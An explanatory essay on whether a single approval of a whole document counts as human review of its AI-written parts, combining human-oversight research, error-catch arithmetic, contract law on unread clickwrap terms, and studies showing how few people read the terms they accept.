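# When approving a whole document counts as human review of its AI-made parts

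## What an approval can show, and what it cannot

When a manager approves a 30-page report, one signature covers every paragraph, including any that an AI system wrote, whether or not the manager read those paragraphs or knew that AI had written them. Organisations often record this approval as human oversight of the AI. The same thing happens with court filings, medical notes, software changes and batches of insurance decisions. Many laws and company policies treat the human check as the reason AI may do the work.

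A *bundled sign-off* is one approval of a whole with several parts, without a separate decision on each. An *AI-made part* is a passage, citation, line of code, decision or action that an AI system produced within the whole. *Human oversight* means that a person checks an AI system's output and is able to notice errors and to stop or correct them. The signature on a bundled sign-off looks the same whether or not there was any human oversight of the AI-made parts.

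There are ordinary reasons why the manager might not have read everything. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* reports on an industry panel they held for business students in New Zealand. They heard there that someone with no expertise in a subject can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to read and repair. They also heard that reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". This is testimony, with no count of how often it happens, but the imbalance in time is easy to believe.

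### Three things a signature may do

The manager's signature may bind the signer or the company to the report's commitments. It may make the signer responsible for explaining what happened and putting things right if the report turns out to be wrong. It may also be evidence that someone reviewed the report.

The United Nations guide to the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a 1996 template for national statutes, lists the functions of a signature on paper: to identify a person, to provide certainty that this person was involved in the act of signing, and to associate the person with the content. Depending on the document, a signature may also show that the signer intended to be bound by a contract or to be associated with a text that someone else wrote. The guide does not list showing that the signer has read the text.

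A signature binds people even to what they haven't read, because others rely on it. If signers could escape by proving that they had skipped a page, the other side would need to find out what they had read before relying on anything. In contract law, Karl Llewellyn's idea of "blanket assent" is that a person who accepts a standard form accepts its unread terms together, as long as they are not unreasonable. Signers also remain answerable for what they haven't read, because answerability comes with their role. A manager who never opened a report still has to answer for it, and for not having opened it.

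Evidence of review concerns what happened before the signature. Reading takes time and tends to leave traces, such as corrections, queries to the author or a source that someone opened. Suppose the log shows that the manager opened the file and approved it three minutes later. That is six seconds a page, which is too fast for a proper reading. An hour would be long enough, but it wouldn't prove that the manager read the document, because they could have left the file open while doing something else.

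A recent study shows how a careful record can keep these functions separate. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies tools used by AI agents by how reversible their actions are. One coauthor, Shaad Sufi, reviewed 150 of the tools. He supplied the first nine ratings interactively, with explanations, then approved AI-proposed ratings for another 139 in batches and put the remaining two on hold for lack of evidence. Every item therefore has a human decision on record, but the study calls this an assisted review, reports no statistic of agreement between raters, and makes no claim of independent agreement. Sufi took responsibility for the 139 ratings by approving them, but the approvals don't show how closely he considered each one.

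With the 30-page report, there may also be nobody who knows which paragraphs to ask about. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) calls the usual statement that "AI was used" often true but weak, because it leaves out what the AI did and whether the author reviewed the result. The paper proposes a record that can cover single paragraphs, with separate entries for how the text was produced and how someone evaluated it. Such a record would still rest on the signer's word, but the signer would be making a claim about a particular paragraph, which others can check.

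### Approval rates and catch rates

The *approval rate* is the share of items put to a reviewer that the reviewer accepts. The *catch rate* is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds. Any system that logs decisions can compute an approval rate, but a catch rate is harder to compute because someone has to know where the errors are.

An approval rate alone does not show how well a reviewer catches errors. If two of 100 paragraphs are wrong, a reviewer who reads nothing approves all 100 and catches neither error, while a perfect reviewer approves 98 and catches both. If all the paragraphs are sound, both reviewers correctly approve all 100. A lower approval rate is no better as evidence, since a reviewer who rejects five paragraphs at random approves 95 and will usually miss both errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats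 oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that separates finding what is there from raising false alarms.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. According to the audit, police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS observes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about whether the officers were judging for themselves. To settle this, we would need to know how many recommendations were wrong and how many of those the officers rejected.

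The worry behind such figures is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. For example, a manager might approve an AI-written revenue figure even though the spreadsheet attached to the report gives a different one.

One way to measure a catch rate is to use a *planted error*, a mistake deliberately put into the material to see whether the reviewer notices it. In airport security, according to the EDPS, software adds fictional threat items to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells the screeners which ones they found and which they missed. A company could do the same with reports if it removed the planted errors before publication.

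### When oversight can work

To judge particular cases, we need an account of what an overseer must have. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. It argues that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

The first condition is causal power, meaning that the person can make a difference to the system or its effects. The manager has it if striking out a paragraph or holding the report back changes what happens. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An approval request that arrives after the report has gone to the client would be another. The second condition is epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to recognise a risk and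 know what would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on any available course and follow through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due. A manager whose bonus depends on sending the report by Friday may lack these.

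Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A company can name a manager as answerable for a statistical claim, but on this account the manager is not morally responsible for an error in it if they had no means of judging it. Taken literally, this means the manager would also not be responsible if they lacked the knowledge because they chose not to open the file. Most people would trace the responsibility back to that choice, which the manager made knowingly and freely. Overseers' own sense of responsibility appears to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about overseeing a drone that crashes, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and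 the crash.

Someone who signs off on a whole report can meet the four conditions to different degrees. Refusing the report stops every paragraph in it, but the signer has to understand each paragraph separately. They can therefore have complete power over a document and epistemic access to only a third of it. For each AI-made part, one can ask whether the signer could have changed it, had what they needed to judge it, had the time and attention to do so, and had reason to care. These conditions help locate a failure of review, but they don't set a threshold for adequate review. Sterz and colleagues leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose because contexts differ.

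### Green's objection, and the replies

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that policies can rely on such people at all. He surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, as most of the research suggests. Some people defer to the algorithm too readily. Police in London, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces this automation bias but does not eliminate it. Other people override the algorithm badly. Judges in several parts of the United States often departed from risk scores, but typically in ways that detained more people or widened racial disparities.

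The second flaw Green identifies matters more for bundled sign-off. Requiring a human check that does not work makes a faulty system look safe to adopt and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such a system should answer for it, and that better oversight would not fix the problem because it would make their choice harder to challenge. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit the justification for public review and approval.

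Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when the decision is due. Many AI-made parts of the manager's report are easier to check. For example, a manager with time can find out whether a cited study exists. The first flaw is therefore most serious for parts that the signer has no independent way to check. The second flaw applies to any approval procedure whose main effect is to reassure people.

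Defenders of oversight accept much of the criticism. Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence is mixed, but they warn against dismissing oversight altogether and point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. Green himself reports one such case, from a child welfare office in Pennsylvania. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the most developed recent answer in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define effective oversight as oversight that lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and argue that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. They also grant Green's point that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control. The EDPS likewise insists that oversight is no substitute for building a system that works.

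There is still no agreement on how to show that a given arrangement works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two methods. An auditor can tick a box to record that the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, or researchers can observe whether overseers detect faulty outputs at work, which is expensive and may not transfer from one setting to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends cheaper measures, such as asking reviewers to give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Both works mostly accept Green's demand for evidence and try to make the evidence affordable, so they do not refute him.

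### How many errors get through

Some arithmetic shows why the catch rate matters so much when one approval covers many parts. Suppose a report has n AI-made parts, each part contains an error with probability p, and the reviewer catches an error with probability d. A given part then carries an error past the reviewer with probability p(1 − d). If errors and catches are independent, the chance that at least one error passes is

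1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

For 40 parts and an error rate of 2%, the results are these:

| Catch rate | Chance that at least one error passes | Errors found per report, on average | Errors missed per report, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 55% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 8% | 0.72 | 0.08 |

These rates are illustrative, though researchers have measured real catch rates among clinicians and programmers. A review that catches 30% of errors is a real review, but it leaves the report not much safer than no review would. To bring the chance of a remaining error below 5%, the manager would need to catch about 94% of errors.

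The third column can mislead an office that relies on the weaker reviewer. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a model of institutions whose reviewers face a growing volume of AI output, that institutions respond to the errors they observe. The weaker reviewer finds a third as many errors as the stronger one, so the office will conclude that its AI is more accurate than it is.

Assuming independence is convenient but often wrong. Errors cluster. If the AI misread one source, every paragraph that draws on it may be wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering makes faulty reports rarer but each faulty report worse. Catches cluster too. A manager with a 30% catch rate might catch about three in ten of the errors in every report, or might catch every error in three reports out of ten and sign the other seven unread. In the second case, the overall chance that a report is approved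 with an error in it is about 39%, close to the 43% in the table, but the chance is zero for the reports the manager read and 55% for the rest.

The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, but the catch rate depends on how much there is to review. In Naito's model, substantive review is possible only if the total time the items need fits within the time the reviewer has. If each of the 40 parts needs three minutes and the manager has half an hour, only ten parts get a proper check. Even if the manager catches 90% of the errors in those ten, the chance that at least one error passes somewhere in the report is about 47%. Naito has not calibrated his model, but he cites evidence from patent offices that fits it. When examiners get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents are less likely to be valid.

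The catch rate depends on the error rate. People check less when errors are rare, and they miss a larger share of them. If a better AI system halved the error rate from 2% to 1% but the manager's catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the same number of errors would get through.

A manager short of time may hand the checking to a second AI system. Naito objects that an approval based on an unverified checker certifies something nobody has reviewed. The arithmetic can include a machine checker only if someone has measured how often it catches the kinds of error the first system makes, because two systems that miss the same errors will both pass the same wrong paragraph.

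## Clicking "I agree": why courts enforce terms that went unread

Long before AI wrote parts of documents, courts had to decide whether approving a whole document binds people to the parts they didn't read. A customer who signs a car rental form accepts a price, a return date and dozens of printed clauses at once, and ticking a box on a website works the same way. American courts usually enforce the whole form because of the *duty to read*, the rule that a contract generally binds the person who signs it, whether or not they read it. The word "duty" is a little misleading, because signers who skip the text do nothing wrong, but they can't use their ignorance of the terms as an excuse.

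The rule rests on the objective theory of assent. Judges consider what a person did and what others could reasonably take it to mean, not what the person privately thought. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that under California law people can agree through conduct if they intend the conduct and know, or have reason to know, that the other side may infer agreement from it. A customer who signs the rental form without paying attention meets this test, because the customer means to sign and has reason to know that the clerk may take the signature as agreement.

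The duty to read has exceptions. Murray (1982), in *The Standardized Agreement Phenomena in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, mentions papers that nobody would take for a contract, such as a parcel check, and forms signed because of physical duress, fraud or misrepresentation. Otherwise, the strict rule binds careless signers to every printed word, which is meant to make them read next time. Murray thinks it won't. Unlike a child who has touched a hot stove, people who lose money to a printed clause go on signing forms unread. He thinks this makes sense for them, because reading every form would be more painful than the occasional loss.

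### Llewellyn's blanket assent

Karl Llewellyn, the principal drafter of the sales article in America's Uniform Commercial Code, wanted courts to enforce forms without pretending that anyone had read them. Hillman and Rachlinski (2002), in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, quote his 1960 book *The Common Law Tradition*. According to Llewellyn, the signer specifically agrees to the "few dickered terms", which the parties bargained over, and to the broad type of the transaction. For the particular clauses in the rest of the form, "there is no assent at all", only "a blanket assent (not a specific assent) to any not unreasonable or indecent terms". This blanket assent doesn't cover a clause that would change or gut the reasonable meaning of the bargain, even if the clause looks decent.

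An Iowa insurance case from 1975 shows how a clause can defeat the purpose of a contract. A business had bought burglary insurance, but the policy covered only break-ins that left visible marks on the outside of the building, and the burglars left none. The court made the insurer pay because an ordinary buyer would not understand burglary that way. It relied on a related doctrine that protects the reasonable expectations of people who buy insurance, but Llewellyn's test would give the same result.

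Hillman and Rachlinski explain blanket assent as a kind of delegation. Someone who buys a manufactured product leaves the choice of parts to the manufacturer, and the sale is valid as long as the product is fit for its ordinary purpose. In the same way, someone who signs a form knowing it contains standard terms leaves the seller to write reasonable ones. Llewellyn trusted sellers to do this because he thought they generally compete to make reasonable offers and know better than judges which terms suit their trade, but he wanted judges to be able to strike out a clause when that trust proved misplaced.

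American judges have two main ways of doing so. One comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Section 211 covers standard forms, and its first subsection follows the duty to read. Under section 211(3), however, a term is not part of the agreement if the drafter has reason to believe that the signer would not have agreed had they known it was there. An official comment gives as examples terms that are bizarre or oppressive, conflict with what the parties bargained for, or defeat the purpose of the deal. An ordinary clause still binds a signer who did not expect it. The test under the section is what the drafter had reason to know, but Arizona's courts, which had produced about half of the cases on it by 1997, ask what the consumer reasonably expected.

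The other is *unconscionability*, a doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. Courts generally look for both a fault in how the signer came to agree, such as important words in fine print, and a term that is itself oppressive. For example, a computer seller's terms required customers with complaints to use arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces a court, and to pay $4,000 for it in advance. Customers could recover only half of the fee even if they won. A New York court found this unconscionable.

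### What courts look for on a screen

A signature at the bottom of a paper form has a well-known meaning, but a click can mean "I agree", "next page" or "download this". Courts in online cases have therefore had to decide when a click counts as agreement to the terms.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on disk. The software showed him a licence that allowed only non-commercial use, and it would not run until he accepted. He then sold access to the data online. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence because Zeidenberg had a chance to read the terms and could have returned the disk if he disliked them.

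The users in *Specht v. Netscape* (2002) clicked a button to download free software. They would have had to scroll further down the page to see any mention of the licence terms. The appeals court in New York held that a reasonably prudent user would not have known about the terms, so clicking the button did not count as accepting them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the link to the terms was in plain view on every page, close to the checkout buttons. The bookseller had cancelled Kevin Nguyen's order for two discounted tablets. The Ninth Circuit would not hold him to the arbitration clause, because the bookseller had not notified him on the site that buying something meant accepting the terms.

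*Nguyen* is an example of *browsewrap*, in which a company treats use of its website as agreement. The Ninth Circuit said in *Chabolla* that courts consistently decline to enforce it. Courts routinely enforce *clickwrap*, in which the user clicks a button or ticks a box to accept. They also usually enforce *scrollwrap*, which makes the user scroll through the whole text before accepting. Most recent disputes concern *sign-in wrap*, in which a page links to the terms and the company treats some other step, such as creating an account, as acceptance.

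For sign-in wrap, the Ninth Circuit applies a two-part test from *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement. The website in *Berman* failed both parts. Its notice was in tiny, barely legible grey type, and nothing told users that pressing "Continue" meant accepting the terms.

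Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to gym classes from ClassPass. She clicked through three screens, each with a link to the terms. On the first, the notice was below a Facebook button that she had no reason to use. On the second, users were to agree "by signing up", but the only button was marked "Continue". On the third, the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" appeared above a button marked "Redeem now". Two judges held that she had not agreed to the terms. The third judge, Jay Bybee, thought she had agreed three times, and warned that minor differences between websites would now produce opposite results.

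A later case supports Bybee. In *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, in April 2026, a federal trial judge in California held a customer to the terms after reviewing similar screens from the same company. He stressed that she had created an account and that one screen was headed "Sign up". Goldman (2026), in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*, notes that the judge made several findings about what a reasonable user would notice or understand without citing any evidence of what consumers think.

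Courts elsewhere also split in 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026). In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, an appeals court held that a small grey link beneath two large red subscription buttons did not bind a subscriber. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, another appeals court enforced terms because a notice just below the button told users that clicking meant consent, though the court called the notice's visibility a close question.

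*Hoover v. Cleo AI*, from a trial court in Pennsylvania, comes close to a controlled comparison. Three customers of one financial app had pressed "Continue" on a 2019 screen that did not explain what the button meant. After the lawsuit had begun, two of them pressed "I agree" on a 2025 screen that displayed the terms. The court put those two customers' claims on hold for arbitration and let the third customer's claims proceed. The company has appealed the ruling on the third customer.

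None of these results depended on whether the customer had read the terms. *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2025) describes an especially clear example, *Massel v. SuccessfulMatch*. A dating site told new users that they needed to review its terms and tick a box. A trial court refused to enforce the terms because the site had not made users scroll through them. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision because Massel had received adequate notice and ticked the box. It did not require any sign that Massel had reviewed the terms. A few days earlier, the same court had refused to enforce the terms of the clothing company Lands' End because the link to them was broken. A company must therefore give customers a real chance to read its terms, even though hardly any of them will do so.

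A company with a clear click doesn't need proof that someone read its terms, but such proof can help show assent when there was no click. *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) describes *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher*, an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision of August 2026. The company had sent a manager four emails about an arbitration agreement and treated his failure to opt out within 45 days as acceptance. Its records showed that the emails had arrived, but not that he had opened them or followed the link. The court held that silence alone was not assent. It contrasted his case with others in which an employee had signed an acknowledgment or it was undisputed that the employee had received and reviewed the agreement.

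### The dispute over one click

Hillman and Rachlinski defend blanket assent, provided courts keep policing unfair terms. They accept that consumers routinely don't read the forms. People are in a hurry, the clerk has no power to change the form, and most of it concerns events they don't expect to happen. But if courts refused to enforce unread forms, courts would throw out the sensible terms along with the exploitative ones, and judges are not good at telling the two apart. They also don't think competition would be enough without the courts. A customer who studies a form does all the work, while every other customer shares the benefit, so too few people study forms to keep sellers honest.

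Critics deny that accepting unread terms is assent. Murray argues that a signer who neither reads nor understands a form written for the other side's benefit is not exercising free choice, which is the essence of a contract. Margaret Jane Radin, in *Boilerplate* (2013), distinguishes consent from sheer ignorance and objects that companies use such forms to cancel statutory rights for millions of people at once.

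*Clicking and Cringing*, a 2007 law review article about software licences, proposes that one click can cover some unread terms but not others, depending on what the terms do. A user who agrees to the transaction can reasonably be taken to accept limits on how they may use the software, since the owner offered it only on those conditions. A term that imposes a duty on the user or takes away a legal right would need the user's express agreement. An arbitration clause would presumably need it too, because it removes the right to go to court.

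The case for blanket assent depends on effective policing of unfair terms. *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (McCoy, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this policing works well. Judges have been reluctant to find terms unconscionable, most consumers cannot afford to sue, and many have accepted clauses that stop them from suing as a group.

McCoy advised on the American Law Institute's restatement of consumer contract law. Its drafters started from the view that notice is meaningless because virtually no consumers read standard terms. Early drafts would have made an oppressive term easier to strike down if it had not influenced many buyers' decisions, even when the customer had signed next to it. Critics objected that this approach had no basis in case law and would require costly expert evidence. The final version, from 2024, generally lets fine print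 bind consumers who had proper notice, subject to defences that McCoy says are often difficult to prove.

Both camps accept that people do not read the terms and that courts enforce them anyway, but they disagree about who should bear the loss when an unread term turns out badly.

### Does the reasoning carry over to AI?

A company might compare a manager's approval of a 30-page AI-assisted report to a clickwrap agreement, because the manager knew that the report contained AI-made parts, had a chance to read them and pressed "Approve". The comparison supports holding the manager responsible for the report, but not recording the approval as a review. A court that enforces a clickwrap agreement doesn't decide whether the customer read it, and would normally enforce it even if the customer proved that they had read none of it.

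The records that companies keep for these disputes also don't prove that anyone read the terms. Proskauer advises companies to store timestamped screenshots of the terms and logs of users' actions, so that they can prove what a user was shown and what the user did. Similar records would settle a dispute over whether the manager approved the report, but they would not prove that anyone had read it, and neither would a log of when the file was open.

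Customers who skip the terms also mostly put their own rights at risk, while overseers who skip an AI-made part often put someone else at risk, such as a patient or a person accused in a police report, who never clicked on anything. The other side relies on the approval for a different reason, too. ClassPass wrote its own terms and wanted only to know that its customer had accepted them, so it lost nothing if she did not read them. A client who relies on the manager's approval wants the figures to be right. The manager's responsibility may help the client get compensation for a mistake, but it does not prevent the mistake.

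Delegation fits even less well. Under blanket assent, the customer leaves the drafting to the seller, and a judge can examine the terms if there is a dispute. When an AI system drafts the text, the overseer is supposed to examine it. If the overseer approves it on trust, as a buyer trusts a manufacturer to choose the parts, nobody examines it until someone complains.

The limits on blanket assent are more useful. By analogy with section 211(3), approval should cover only the parts that the signer could expect. For example, the manager might ask for a summary of the year's sales, and the AI might add a promise to refund every dissatisfied customer. An employee who noticed the promise and passed the report on without mentioning it should not be able to say later that the manager approved the promise, because the employee had good reason to believe that the manager would have refused to sign.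 The company may still owe something to customers who read the promise and believed it, because they had no reason to suspect a mistake.

However, expectation is a poor guide to errors, because it picks out parts that are unusual for the kind of document, and many AI errors look ordinary. A manager expects a sales report to contain a revenue figure, so a blanket approval covers a false one, even though a review is meant to catch that kind of error.

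Companies can borrow two ideas from the contract disputes. The first is to sort the parts of a document by what they do, as *Clicking and Cringing* suggests for contract terms. The manager could approve the background section along with everything else but decide separately on any passage that commits the company to something or affects a person's rights. The second is to make clear what the button means. It was not clear from Chabolla's "Redeem now" button that clicking it meant accepting terms, and a manager's "Approve" can mean either "I have checked this" or "send it out". With a button marked "I have checked these figures against the accounts", the manager would at least be making a definite claim that could turn out to be false.

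A screen's design can also discourage review without anyone intending it. Hillman and Rachlinski point out that online sellers test different page layouts and keep the ones that sell most. If a layout sells more because it discourages people from reading the terms, a seller who tracks only sales will adopt it without knowing why it works. A company that adjusts its review screen to speed up approvals could discourage reading in the same way and believe it was improving the screen.

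## How many people read the terms they accept

Courts can enforce unread terms without knowing how many people read them. Researchers have tried to measure readership by logging which pages shoppers open, timing how long people spend on the text, and hiding absurd clauses in it.

### What shoppers open

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) found that no more than about two in every thousand shoppers at software retailers opened the licence agreement. The study used browsing records for January 2007 from 45,091 American households, which had installed a program that logged every page they visited and how long they stayed. It covered 66 software companies whose customers could open the licence before buying but didn't have to. Many visitors to such sites only want a manual or an update, so the researchers defined a shopper in three ways, from anyone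 who viewed two pages to only those who started to pay. The share who opened the licence barely changed between definitions, and of the 3,534 shoppers who reached the checkout, six opened it.

The rate of one or two in a thousand overstates reading, because the study counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for at least one second. The median stay was 29 seconds, while the average licence ran to about 2,300 words, which would take most adults eight to ten minutes to read. The published version of the study (Bakos and colleagues, 2014) covers 90 companies and reports the same rate.

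These shoppers could buy without seeing the terms. Marotta-Wurgler (2011), in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, tested whether more people read the terms when they have to click "I agree". The American Law Institute had recommended such a click for online software sales, partly to encourage reading. She followed 47,399 households to 81 retailers and found that a required click raised viewing by 0.36 percentage points (given as "percent" in the paper), or one more shopper viewing the terms for every 278.

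The real effect may be smaller still. The 0.36 is an average of six estimates, and the largest, 1.32 points, comes from just three readers among 205 shoppers at the checkout. The other five average about 0.16. When Marotta-Wurgler controlled for differences between companies, products and shoppers, the effect turned slightly negative under the broader definitions of a shopper and was not statistically significant at the checkout. Three of the retailers displayed the whole licence beside the button, so nobody could buy without opening it. Customers spent a median of 65 seconds on that page, including the time they needed to type in personal details.

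The data in both studies are old, and other measurements are higher. A Behavioural Insights Team report for the British government cites estimates that anywhere from under 1% to roughly 20% of people open terms or privacy policies. More recent work still finds little reading. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) asked people how often they accept terms before reading them, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and the average answer was 7.06. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that quizzed people on a privacy policy. One group spent an average of 18.6 seconds on the text, and those in the group who admitted that they hadn't fully read it spent 6.5 seconds.

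### Clauses planted for readers to find

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Jeff Sovern's account of the study on a consumer law blog. About three quarters chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. All the participants then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment.

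Of the participants, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed the planted clauses. Since only about 2% noticed the clauses, most of the 7% who declined the terms must also have missed them and declined for some other reason.

Students joining an imaginary network had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nobody could enforce such a clause. But age doesn't seem to explain the result. YFile, York University's news site, reports that in a later study Obar co-authored, most participants aged 50 and over also rushed through the consent process.

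PC Pitstop, a software company, put a clause in its own licence promising money to anyone who wrote in about it. According to the company's *4 Years Later*, one customer did so after five months and more than 3,000 sales, and received $1,000. (Larry Magid's February 2005 article gives four months and 3,000 downloads.) The company, now called PC Matic, repeated the test in 2015. According to its *Jackpot from the Fine Print*, about 60,000 people downloaded the software before someone claimed the $500 prize. These were publicity exercises, and they count only the readers who believed the offer and wrote in. Others may have seen the clause and taken it for a trick.

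### Why skipping the terms can be sensible

Suppose a licence takes nine minutes to read and the customer values their time at $20 an hour. Reading it then takes $3 worth of time. Suppose also that a harsh clause has a one in a thousand chance of someday costing the customer $500, and that knowing about it would give them an even chance of avoiding the loss. On average, reading then saves the customer 25 cents. These figures are invented, but they would have to be very different to make reading worthwhile. The customer can't change the clause, so they can use the knowledge only by buying elsewhere, where the terms may be no better. Reading is even harder to justify for longer texts. Analyses cited in *Designing for Understanding* (2026) found that terms for social media services average more than 6,000 words.

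The browsing records partly support this explanation. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or the software was free, both of which give a buyer more reason to be suspicious. Marotta-Wurgler concludes that shoppers skip the terms because they expect little benefit from reading them, rather than because the terms take effort to find. She suggests that some customers may do best to look up the terms only after something goes wrong.

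In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) surveyed 182 American students, and about 80% said they don't really read the terms they accept. Of these, 31% said the agreements are too long and 30% said they are all the same. Many also said they had no choice but to accept. Only 7% found the text incomprehensible. Students who enjoy demanding mental work were no more likely to read the terms than the others, which counts against the idea that people skip them because they dislike thinking hard.

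Yet people who skip the terms because they think they know them can be wrong. In the same survey, 61% believed that such agreements don't allow the company to collect and share information about them, but the agreements commonly do.

Plaut and Bartlett then tried to change these beliefs. They told 257 other students that they were testing a new music website, and analysed the results for 240. Some students saw long terms adapted from those of iTunes, Apple's music store, and others saw a bullet-point summary with a link to the full text. The students also saw different notes on the page before the terms. One version said the terms were "not the usual yada, yada", and another said users could modify them. Afterwards the students took a quiz on the terms, on which guessing would have scored about 43%.

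| What the students saw | Average time on the terms | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Long terms, ordinary note | 35 seconds | 57% |
| Long terms, "not the usual yada, yada" | 101 seconds | 57% |
| Long terms, users could modify them | 66 seconds | 60% |
| Short terms, ordinary note | 45 seconds | 66% |

The "yada, yada" note nearly tripled the time that students spent on the long terms, but they understood no more of them. The summary improved scores while adding about ten seconds to the time students spent. Each of these groups had only about 20 students, but the summary's advantage held across all the notes, with average scores of 69% with it and 57% without it. Students who spent longer also generally scored higher. Thirteen students declined the terms, and ten of them had seen the short version. Plaut and Bartlett caution that part of the effect may come from novelty, which would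 wear off if every website adopted the same format.

### Can a few readers protect everyone else?

In 1979, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a few careful customers can keep terms fair for everyone, which would make it matter less that most people don't read them. Economists call this the *informed minority* argument. A seller can't tell which customers read the terms, so it offers everyone the same ones. If harsh terms drive away enough readers, the seller loses more in sales than it saves, so it will offer everyone good terms. The judge in *ProCD*, the telephone directory case, reasoned similarly when he wrote that competition among vendors protects consumers.

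How many readers would this take? Imagine a program that sells for $100 and costs almost nothing to copy. A year of free support would cost the seller $20 per customer. With 1,000 customers, a seller who includes the support makes $80,000. A seller who leaves it out makes $100 from each customer who stays. If two customers read the terms and leave, that seller still makes $99,800. Including the support pays only if more than 200 of the 1,000 would leave without it. In general, if every reader rejects bad terms and everyone else buys regardless, the share of readers must exceed

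(g − b) / (p − b)

where p is the price, g is the seller's cost per customer with good terms and b is the cost with bad ones.

The $20 estimate comes from Bakos and colleagues. They found that software companies charged on average 25 to 30% of a product's price for a year of maintenance and support, and judged that providing it costs about 20% of that price. The share of readers they observed, about 0.1%, is 200 times too small to make sellers offer maintenance and support. On a $100 program, that share of readers could protect only terms that cost the seller less than about ten cents.

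Customers might learn about the terms without opening them, for example from reviews. Bakos and colleagues looked for evidence of this on 25 popular consumer and technology sites. Three of 148,552 browsing sessions included a page with information about licences.

None of this proves that software licences are unfair. Sellers may also worry about their reputation, which these data cannot measure. Marotta-Wurgler cites her earlier study of 515 software retailers, in which the terms of those who revealed them only after payment were no more one-sided than the rest. One reader with an audience can also have more effect than a few individual shoppers. Plaut and Bartlett recount how Facebook extended its rights over content that users had deleted. Users seem not to have noticed until a consumer blog publicised the change, after which more than 38,000 joined a protest group.

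### Warning only about bad surprises

Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz argue in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* against trying to make people read whole contracts. People learn about terms in other ways, such as from friends or similar purchases. Someone who buys a new car knows, without reading anything, that the warranty will run out. Ayres and Schwartz would let a company enforce a term like this even if the company had hidden it, because customers already expect it.

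They are concerned with *term optimism*, which occurs when customers expect a contract to be more favourable than it is. Their example is a homeowner who believes that an insurance policy covers flood damage when the policy excludes it. They argue that the law should make companies draw attention to that exclusion and leave out warnings about terms that people already know, since customers can take in only so much information. The students who thought that online agreements don't allow data sharing made the same kind of mistake, so data sharing would be a candidate for a warning.

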